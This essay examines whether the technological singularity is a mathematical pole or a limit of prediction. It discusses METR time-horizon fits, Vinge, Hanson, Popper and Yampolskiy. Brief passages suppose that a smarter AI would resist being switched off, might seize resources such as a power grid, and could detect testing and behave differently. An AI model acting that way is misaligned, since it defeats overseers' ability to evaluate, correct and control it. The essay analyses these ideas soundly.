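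The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of a mechanism that could cause a singularity instead of extrapolating a curve. In the model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, growth accelerates without limit if computers and other capital can replace labour easily enough. Well before any singularity, capital's share of national income would rise toward 100%, productivity would grow faster and faster, and information technology would make up more and more of the capital stock. Most of his tests for these signs were negative. A few of the shares were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the critical point would be roughly a century away.

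Nordhaus's data predate the boom in AI investment, so economists would need to repeat the tests before drawing conclusions about the present. But his approach has a clear advantage over von Foerster's, because if the signs fail to appear, economists can learn that the theory is wrong while the supposed singularity is still far off.

### METR's time horizons

Of the measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon looks like the best candidate for a hyperbola, since it is a length of time and has no built-in maximum. The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. The last column gives the doubling time implied by each step from the previous model.

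| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | about 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | about 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 2 months |

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

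This record shows some acceleration: in the January data, the average doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a horizon that needs 89 days for its next doubling would reach infinity in 178 days. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5, that would have happened in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both later estimated the doubling time at about four months, which is longer than 89 days. The record therefore fits a switch from one exponential to a faster one at least as well as it fits a curve that reaches infinity.

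Soon after METR published its result for GPT-5 in August 2025, a writer on an online forum argued that the time horizons were already following a hyperbola. He fitted curves of the form C/(t_s − t)^q and reported much smaller errors than for an exponential. The date t_s, when the curve reaches infinity, was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday date. He cautioned that an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do a professional software engineer's tasks, whatever their length, and would not by itself be a technological singularity.

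Another user read the code and found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting to logarithms minimises percentage errors, so a 10% miss counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5. The author then compared both curves by their squared errors in ordinary units, where a 10% miss on GPT-5's 214 minutes counts about 3,700 times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, so the exponential was bound to look bad.

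When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. His longer write-up gives 0.209 for the hyperbola. When he fitted both curves to the horizons' logarithms, the hyperbola did much worse. The original author accepted the correction and posted a notice of it above his article.

Another warning in his own results was that the fit kept improving as he raised q, all the way to q = 40. He set the high values aside because powers in physics are usually near 1. But a hyperbola with a high power and a distant pole is almost an exponential, because its growth rate, q/(t_s − t), hardly changes while the pole is far away. The fit was therefore improving as the curve moved toward an exponential. The critic's exponential grew at a rate of about 1.84 a year, doubling every four and a half months, and a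 hyperbola with q = 40 matches that rate when the pole is about 22 years off.

### How much data a pole requires

Short series make such disputes hard to settle. Suppose a hyperbola has a value of 1 four years before it reaches infinity, and rises to 2 after two years. An exponential through the same two endpoints stays within about 6% of it over those two years, which is less than the typical scatter in von Foerster's population estimates. After another year the hyperbola reaches 4, and an exponential through the new endpoints differs from it by up to 26%, so a researcher with fairly good data could tell them apart.

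METR's series covers more than seven doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. This counts heavily against the simplest hyperbola, which already missed the last few points in the forum author's own fit, but does not exclude hyperbolas with higher powers. The critic also tried a double exponential and an S-shaped curve. The double exponential fitted almost exactly as well as the exponential and implied much faster future growth. The S-shaped curve had a lower error, as expected from a curve with more adjustable parameters, and implied much slower growth. The fit alone is not enough to choose between these forecasts.

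The choice of measure can decide the answer before anyone fits a curve. In February 2026, Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted a hyperbola to five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a language model
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot
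- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, meaning abilities that appear without anyone having designed them

Pedersen wrote the piece partly as a joke, with a countdown accurate to the millisecond, but reported the method openly. When all five series had to share one pole, the best fit always put it at the latest date the search allowed, since a hyperbola with a very distant pole is practically a straight line. Pedersen then fitted each series separately, and only the count of papers fitted best with a pole at a definite date, in 2034. Removing that series moved the date back to the latest one allowed, while removing any other changed nothing. Three of the MMLU scores were wrong, but correcting them did not move the date.

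Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate and that only human excitement is accelerating. The claim about excitement is a fair description of the papers, although their number also depends on how many people work on AI and how fashionable the word "emergent" is. The claim about constant improvement doesn't follow. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code are percentages that can't exceed 100, so they can't reach infinity. Copilot's series also had only two points, which any curve with two adjustable constants fits perfectly. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so the straight line there means exponential growth.

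Two of the four measures that Pedersen called linear could never have shown a pole, so their failure to diverge is not evidence against one. A third was growing exponentially.

### An infinite time horizon without unlimited ability

METR's measure has the opposite problem, since it can become infinite too easily. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows how long skilled people take. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve has the form

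ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log2 t,

where a measures success on one-minute tasks and b is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log2 t = a/b and the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. The formula divides by the slope.

Suppose several models all succeed on 90% of one-minute tasks, so that a is about 2.2, and differ only in b:

| Slope b | Time horizon at 50% success |
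|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.2 | 34 hours |
| 0.1 | 7.8 years |
| 0 | infinite |

The last model still fails one task in ten at every length. Its horizon is infinite only because longer tasks are no harder for it than short ones. A model that succeeded 70% of the time at every length would also have an infinite horizon at the 50% level, but it would have no horizon at the 80% level, because its success rate would be below 80% even on the shortest tasks. Under METR's method, the time horizon could therefore have a coordinate singularity, as Ord suggested.

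The slope is especially hard to estimate when a model can do most of the longest tasks. Its few failures may be due more to unclear instructions or a faulty scoring program than to the length of the tasks. The curve then crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, where there are no results, so a handful of successes or failures can shift the crossing point a long way. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its tests can't distinguish a horizon of several hundred hours from an infinite one, so they could not have confirmed a pole in May 2026 if there had been one.

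METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR did the calculation, and METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. This uncertainty matters because the whole argument about the series is whether the doubling time has changed by a month or two. Longer tasks would help, but 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and METR has to find a skilled person to do such a task in order to time it properly.

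## The view that the word names a limit of prediction

Some people use "singularity" to mean the point after which humans can no longer forecast events, because much cleverer minds are driving them. The difficulty of fitting curves to data doesn't affect this definition, which doesn't require any quantity to become infinite and allows the minds to arrive slowly or quickly.

### Forecasting a cleverer mind

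The argument starts from how people ordinarily predict one another's behavior. A shopkeeper who wants to know whether a rival will cut prices imagines what he would do in the rival's position. This works because he could have thought of any option the rival is likely to think of. If the rival were much cleverer, he would find options the shopkeeper could not, and the shopkeeper's forecast would leave them out. If minds much cleverer than ours made the important inventions and decisions, our forecasts of everything that depends on those inventions and decisions would fail too.

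People can usually remedy ordinary ignorance by gathering more information, as when a pollster who can't call an election interviews more voters. The shopkeeper can't fix his forecast this way because he is missing an idea that he would have to be cleverer to have.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge stated the conclusion but did not spell out the premise about modelling other minds. Yudkowsky spelled it out in 2007 when he described Vinge's school, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* turns the premise into a short proof. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence, and no person is one, so no person can always predict what it would do. As LessWrong notes, this does not rule out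 all predictions. Someone might still predict nine decisions out of ten, or predict the outcome without knowing any of the decisions.

Vinge compared animals and people mainly by how fast they solve problems. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He expected computers that run such trials even faster to open a gap as wide as the one between people and "the lower animals".

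Speed alone would make many forecasts fail. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In one of the masters' days, the prisoner has about 2,700 years to plan an escape. The masters might be able to understand every step of the plan, but they would not have time to work through it.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human's but faster, and he thought a strong kind would involve more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. A forum post, *why do people think humans are stupid*, argues that nothing could surpass people the way people surpass ants. It says that complex language and abstraction made human thinking different in kind from that of other animals, and that there will be no further difference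 of that sort. According to the post, a superintelligence would have faster processing, a larger working memory and quicker recall.

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar objection in 1998 in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which he invited comments on the idea and Vinge replied to them. Hanson wrote that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only intuitions.

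Hanson may well be right about understanding, but a forecast has to be made before the event. If people need ten years to understand an invention that a machine makes in a day, they can't predict it, though they can explain it later. People can also predict things they don't fully understand. In the mailing-list debate that followed, Damien Sullivan mentioned hearing that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet any passenger can predict roughly when it will land.

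### The wall that science-fiction writers met

Vinge drew his evidence from his own trade, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and he reported in 1993 that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, let alone galactic ones, seemed to belong to beings cleverer than people. Vinge expected the problem to spread to other creative work. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

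This is one writer's testimony about colleagues he mostly does not name. A novel is also an unusually hard test of foresight, because it needs particular characters whose choices readers can follow. A correct forecast that machines will run most factories by 2050 would be useful, but it would not be enough to give a novelist a plot.

Writers kept producing science fiction despite the wall. In notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge said that they had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them away from the story. In some of his own fiction, he used the Slow Zone, a region where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years. The tricks give some support to his report of a wall, since writers would hardly need them if superhuman characters were easy to write. The idea of a wall is also still part of the genre's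 definition of the term. SF Encyclopedia describes the singularity as technology accelerating "off the map" into unpredictable regions.

### Horizon or singularity

Forecasts can fail while every quantity stays finite, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon even though the curvature there is finite. Naam's objection that smarter-than-human AI would not be a division by zero therefore does not refute this view. Vinge told the 1998 commentators that he had not meant anything would become infinite. He said the word's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested infinity, and that he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, despite its religious associations.

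A weakness of this defence is that "horizon" fits the comparison with a black hole better than "singularity" does. *The event horizon is near*, a short note on Kurzweil, proposes switching to "horizon". It reserves "singularity" for a place where something infinite happens and describes an event horizon as a surface beyond which one can never know anything.

A defender can answer that physicists also use "singularity" for a place where their theory no longer yields predictions. Vinge gave a version of this answer in 1998, when he said he had borrowed the word from general relativity for "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. As it stands, this definition is too broad. The hyperbolic model of world population failed in the 1960s, but people don't call that decade a singularity.

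At an event horizon, by contrast, the theory still holds and the outside observer only lacks information. The argument from greater intelligence is mostly about missing information too. The clever rival's decision has a definite content and obeys the known laws of physics, but the shopkeeper can't work it out, so "horizon" describes his situation better than "singularity" does.

Other passages in Vinge's 1993 paper describe something closer to a singularity. He asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and argued that our ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with only slow links between them. Suppose someone in 1993 tried to forecast the number of voters in a city a century later. If the minds living there merge and divide several times a day, the question may have no definite answer, however much information the forecaster has, just as 1/0 has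 no value. Someone would first have to replace the concept of a voter. This is a real parallel with physics, but it depends on a technology for merging minds, since greater intelligence alone would not make voters impossible to count.

Naam also rejected the word "horizon". He wrote that digital minds at or above human level would not be an event horizon that is "impossible to peer over", but he gave no argument about forecasting. The remark follows his case against runaway self-improvement, in which he said that Intel's use of computers to design better computers had produced "neither a FOOM nor an event horizon" ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden runaway). He added that the first smarter-than-human AI would not take over the world or come close to equalling the tens of thousands of minds whose work had made it possible.

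If he is right, the argument from greater intelligence fails in the early years, because a machine that is one capable worker among many does not drive events. The argument can still apply later, since it needs a large gap in intelligence between the forecasters and the minds they are trying to forecast, however slowly that gap opens. If machines pulled far ahead over a century, people at the end of it would find prediction as difficult as if the change had taken a week.

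### How much would be unpredictable

People who call the future unpredictable may mean that nothing about it can be foreseen, that certain things about it can't be, or only that forecasts will become less reliable. Vinge moved between these claims, which require very different evidence.

The claim that nothing can be predicted after the singularity is hard to hold consistently. In his 1993 paper, Vinge forecast "extremely high-bandwidth networking" after the singularity. In 1998 he said he did not expect superhuman minds to work out first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers. These are predictions about a supposedly unknowable period. Hanson wrote that year that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked to use the word.

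Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. People might then be able to follow its aims even if they could not reproduce its hunches.

The claim that particular matters would be unpredictable is more useful, provided its proponents specify which ones. Hal Finney (1998), a contributor to the mailing-list debate, took the comparison between people and insects literally. A butterfly has a simple model of the world that lets it find flowers and avoid predators. It keeps away from people as it does from other large animals. This model captures almost nothing of human life, but keeping away is reasonable because some people do try to catch butterflies.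 Lice, fleas and cockroaches, with equally crude models, have thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that people might correctly predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour even if they understood very little of the thinking behind it.

However, his examples are all survivors. An insect that avoids people has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. A crude model can therefore be right about everything it covers and still leave out the event that matters most.

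The weakest and most believable version of this view is Vinge's claim that progress in a superhuman world would, at the very least, be "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" than in the past. Researchers could test whether forecasts become less reliable by asking forecasters for probabilities and comparing their accuracy before and after smarter-than-human AI arrives. But wars, epidemics and financial crises also make forecasts worse. For the term to describe a unique event, its defenders would have to say how much accuracy will fall, on which questions and for how long. Hanson ended the 1998 debate disappointed on this point, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

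### The horizon of a weather forecast

Meteorologists already work with a limit of prediction that has a formula. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two almost identical states develop into very different ones. While the difference between them is small, it grows on average as e^(Lt), where t is time and L is the rate of growth. A forecast therefore remains useful for a time of

(1/L) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

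Suppose errors in wind speed double every two days, so that L is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.347 per day. If the first measurements are wrong by 0.5 metres per second and a user can tolerate an error of 8, the ratio is 16. Its natural logarithm is 2.77, and 2.77/0.347 gives a horizon of eight days. Other measurements and other users have different horizons:

| Initial error | Horizon if the user tolerates 2 m/s | If 4 m/s | If 8 m/s |
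|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| 0.5 m/s | 4 days | 6 days | 8 days |
| 0.25 m/s | 6 days | 8 days | 10 days |

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days. To forecast the wind 30 days ahead to within 8 metres per second, meteorologists would need an initial error of about a quarter of a millimetre per second.

Better data may help even less than that. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated that errors in small features, such as clouds, grow much faster than errors in whole weather systems, so each finer level of measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. In his model, even the largest weather patterns are predictable only a few weeks ahead, however good the measurements are.

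The laws of physics still hold beyond this horizon, and no quantity becomes infinite there. The forecast error stops growing once it is as large as the typical difference between two random days in the same season. From then on, the best forecast is the seasonal average. Nobody can say a year ahead whether it will rain in Oslo on 20 January, but January there will almost certainly be colder than July.

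A weather forecaster's horizon also moves forward each day. On 1 March, a forecaster with an eight-day horizon can predict the weather up to 9 March. A day later, with new measurements, she can predict it up to 10 March. The horizon is always eight days ahead of her, and it fell on 9 March only because she was forecasting on 1 March.

### A moving horizon or a fixed event

Vinge described a fixed event, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. If it happened in 2030, a forecaster in 1993 could have seen up to 37 years ahead, and that range would shrink by a year every year, whereas a weather forecaster's range stays about the same. Long-range forecasts should therefore fail first. Ten-year forecasts would start to fail if made after 2020, and one-year forecasts only if made after 2029.

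Some of Vinge's observations fit a moving horizon better. When he began writing in the mid-1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If faster change reduces people's foresight in this way, the horizon moves closer gradually, with no date at which foresight suddenly ends.

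Hanson's 1998 analysis supports this reading. He expected most thoughtful people to agree that it is very hard to envision our descendants and their world after a billion more years of technical progress. In his view, Vinge's distinctive claim was that a comparable transformation could happen within a few years of superhuman AI appearing. The limit is then on how much change people can foresee, so the number of years ahead they can predict depends on the speed of change.

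A simple model can test whether such a limit would settle at one date. Suppose forecasters can foresee as much progress as 20 years would bring at the present pace. If the pace stays constant, their horizon is always 20 years away. If the pace doubles every year, the horizon is 3.9 years away at first, about six months away after five years, and a week away after ten. The horizon gets very close, but its date keeps moving later, so every date eventually comes into view.

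Solomonoff's series gives a different result. At the start, when the pole is four years away, the same forecasters can see to within 34 hours of it. When one year remains, they can see to within about nine hours of it. They cannot see past the pole at any time before it. In this model, a horizon that depends on the amount of change settles at a fixed date only if total progress becomes infinite by then.

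A definite date without an infinity must therefore come from a particular event, which for Vinge was the creation of superhuman intelligence. The more quickly that event happens, the more definite the date. In his 2003 notes, Vinge described a hard takeoff as a transition of a few hundred hours and a soft one as a transition of decades, perhaps more than a century. A soft takeoff would give people time to revise their forecasts as they went along. *The event horizon is near* describes something similar in a black hole, where the horizon always appears further down to an observer falling in.

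A prediction horizon also depends on who is forecasting. Someone who kept pace with the new minds, through the computer links or biological improvements that Vinge described, might never reach the limit that a person with an unchanged mind would face.

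## What could be predicted about a world with smarter-than-human AI

People may be able to predict the outcomes of a superintelligence's actions even if no one can always predict the actions themselves. A weaker mind can often foresee what a stronger one will achieve without knowing how. Whether the singularity is a limit of prediction therefore depends on how much people can forecast in this way.

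### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what he was claiming when he called Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. He was too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His claim was that Kasparov would win, and enough defeats would have proved it wrong.

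He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport, even without knowing where in the city the trip begins.

The Elo rating system puts numbers on such beliefs. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

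where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The result of a game is hardest to predict when the players are equally skilled and gets easier to predict as the gap in skill widens, although the weaker player still can't predict the stronger player's moves. The two kinds of prediction can be compared using information theory, which measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log2 p bits. If each position allows 32 legal moves and a beginner thinks them all equally likely, each move by a master surprises him by 5 bits, or 200 bits over 40 moves. If he is 99% sure that the master will win, his average surprise at the result is only 0.08 bits. The LessWrong entry *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which people become less sure of a program's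 exact actions and surer of where they will lead.

Yudkowsky found it remarkable that anyone could predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A reader objected in *SEQ RERUN: Belief in Intelligence* that this is also possible with coin tosses. Nobody can predict one toss, but 10,000 tosses will give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time. The reader was right that unpredictable steps are nothing special, but a forecast based on an agent's aim can survive surprises that would ruin one based on averages. If roadworks close a street, a driver heading for the airport takes another and still gets there, whereas nothing corrects the total number of heads if someone bends the coin.

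### What chess leaves out

Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's result because he knew what Kasparov wanted. To predict the outcome of the drive, he had to assume that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan a route and knew the city. The prediction fails if any of these assumptions is wrong.

The ability of a new kind of system is hard to judge because ratings are based on past games. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, expected to beat the program AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1, although everyone knew the rules and each side's goal.

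Chess also makes prediction easier by limiting what a program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a website about AI safety, describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over. A smarter-than-human AI that acted in the wider world would have options that nobody had listed.

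How well people can predict what a smarter-than-human AI could do depends on how well they understand the domain. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. People understand chemistry well enough to say that no AI, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. They understand human psychology much less well, and past tricks for exploiting it have often come as a surprise, so it would be rash to assume that a smarter AI could not find more.

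The chess example also pits a strong player against a weak one. If many AI systems of equal ability pursued conflicting aims, each contest would belong in the top row of the table, and knowing that all the systems were highly capable would not help anyone predict which would win.

### The exchange of 1998

Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept for a 1998 exchange, and 13 did. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could equal human minds, but he noted that these commenters most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

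Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas in Vinge's work: extremely rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He asked whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity. He thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so created a mental block. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not tell which actions would help it go well and would have no reason to try.

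That consequence is unwelcome, but it is not a refutation, because the world might be like that. It does show that anyone who works for a better outcome assumes some ability to predict. Vinge assumed it too when he wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

Bostrom then made his own predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought its values would determine what the world looked like, because its technology would let it rearrange matter as it wished. He expected its creators to choose those values, so a few possible futures could be predicted by listing the values that influential people might hold.

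Like the forecast about Kasparov, this one is inferred from a goal and the ability to reach it. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to determine what a given value implied, such as which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure. He also assumed that the creators would make no serious mistake in passing on their values, and most of the forecast depends on this assumption. Yampolskiy holds that an agent's final goals can be completely arbitrary. If the creators lost control of the goals, the short list of possible futures would grow very long.

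Hanson thought the view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members do, so the machine should be compared with all of humanity, including its sciences of mind. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to bother with analysis. Vinge did not, and he still intuitively favoured the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he wrote that he liked to speculate about them himself.

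Vinge also made forecasts about the period before the singularity. If programmers kept building large systems with deterministic methods, he would bet that software would become too complex to manage and that no singularity would happen. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in terms of animals. Fourteen years later, in 2012, neural networks that learn from examples began to displace hand-written methods in image recognition. This was one success among many loosely worded guesses, but it fits his view that foresight works reasonably well until the singularity and then fails.

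### Physical limits, competition and common subgoals

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, pointed out that predicting does not require certainty. Anyone who thinks some futures are more likely than others is already predicting, and physics rules out some futures almost completely. Special relativity, for example, implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think no machine will signal that fast.

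People can also derive new limits from old physics. Two papers in 1982 showed, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state, if they could measure success objectively. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear but unattainable goals.

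Forecasts of this kind are reliable but leave out most of what people want to know. No one can infer who will govern or whether there will be jobs from the fact that signals cannot travel faster than light.

Even a smarter-than-human AI would be limited in what it could predict. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk. After twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Greater intelligence would not help, because nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a broader argument by two critics, Anderson and Lawrence, who argue that a complex environment limits prediction and so limits how much any mind can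 gain from being more intelligent.

Limits on prediction restrict intelligence less than they seem to. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play by watching it and hitting it again when it comes back, without calculating twelve bounces ahead. A machine that reacted a thousand times faster could control many things it could not forecast.

Economic competition might let us predict behaviour without understanding the minds involved. Suppose a metal sells for 100 dollars in one city and 120 in another, and shipping costs 5. Any trader who wants money has reason to buy in the first city and sell in the second, so the gap should shrink to about 5 dollars. This should hold even for very strange minds, as long as they compete. Bostrom made a general version of this claim, but he suspected there might not be several independent agents to compete.

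Vinge's doubts about personal identity raise another difficulty for prediction. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he said he preferred "singularity" to "horizon" partly because a horizon suggests that the same traveller continues and sees further. He thought the change might be more like an embryo becoming a child. If minds kept merging and dividing, it could be unclear who owned resources such as metal. But companies also merge and divide, and their trade still evens out prices.

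The broadest forecast is that a smarter-than-human AI would pursue subgoals that are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips both need energy and computers, and both will do better if nobody switches them off. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment in which people find a huge alien machine. They could infer from its superconducting cables that it moved electrical power efficiently, even if they had no idea what the power was for.

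Yampolskiy calls such subgoals universal, which is too strong. An AI whose only task was to switch itself off at noon would have no reason to protect itself after noon. The forecast is also very imprecise. A machine that seeks energy might buy solar panels or seize the power grid, and these would affect people nearby very differently.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can know a discovery in advance, because anyone who knew it would already have made it. For example, no one in 1890 could have forecast nuclear weapons in any detail, because Ernest Rutherford did not discover the atomic nucleus until 1911.

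Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not always its date or effects. A chip maker can forecast that next year's processors will be faster without having designed them. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as economists' predictions of what will happen in given circumstances. In the chess example, his argument leaves room for predicting some of the results even though it shows that nobody can predict the moves.

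Popper's argument applies to every society that learns, with or without AI, so it does not single out one event. It fits Michael Lorrey's view, expressed in the 1998 discussion, that a singularity is the horizon of a person's vision and always lies in the future. If smarter machines made discoveries faster, people could not predict as far ahead. The machines' own foresight would also be limited, since Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

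AI could still create an imbalance in who can predict whose discoveries. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will work out next year, but the pupil can't predict the teacher's research. Similarly, smarter-than-human machines might be able to predict people's discoveries, while people could not predict the machines' discoveries.

### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter-than-human system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The proof is essentially the one behind the event horizon thesis: anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as it is.

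The proof's weak step is the inference that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's decisions would be as smart as that agent. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue by working through its program on paper. In principle, someone could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute, a single second of its search would take about 380 years. At the end, the person would have the right move without having become any better at chess. This kind of prediction is impractical because of the time it takes, which is not a factor in the proof.

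Developers could predict how a system will behave without being as clever as it is, by running a copy in a test environment and watching what it does. This works only if the test reproduces the relevant circumstances, and a clever system might notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability does not rule out forecasts that are better than random, so his proof, even if sound, does not establish a prediction horizon beyond which forecasts are no better than chance or base rates. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some simple computer models is predictable even though no shortcut can predict their exact behaviour.

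He proposes estimating how surprising a system will be from the gap in intelligence between it and the observer. The chess beginner is a counterexample. Each of the master's moves surprises the beginner by 5 bits, but so would each move of someone who played at random. The difference shows only in the results, because the master usually wins.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof alone, because people can sometimes guarantee a result without knowing the steps. A programmer can prove that a sorting program puts every list in order, including lists nobody has seen. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, rules out a single method that decides such questions for every program, but it does not prevent proofs about particular programs. Nobody knows whether something similar could be proved about a superintelligence.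 It would be much harder, because nobody has an exact definition of a safe result to use in place of "in order".

### How well people forecast AI

AI forecasts so far have included large errors and large disagreements. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting other matters. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

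Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, give far earlier dates for comparable systems. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI systems' time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

Different estimates of the doubling time explain little of the gap between AGI forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks in February 2026, and a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 7.4 doublings away. A model would reach it in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in the middle of 2030 if each takes seven. Someone who accepts either trend and still expects AGI in 2050 must believe that success on these tasks falls far short of competence in every profession. That disagreement is about evidence, and it should narrow as people try the systems in more professions.

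Forecasts of benchmark scores have consistently been too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), from the same institute, says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A consistent error can be corrected. If a weather forecaster's temperatures are always three degrees too low, anyone can improve her forecasts by adding three. No such correction would help beyond a true horizon, so a horizon would not produce this pattern of errors.

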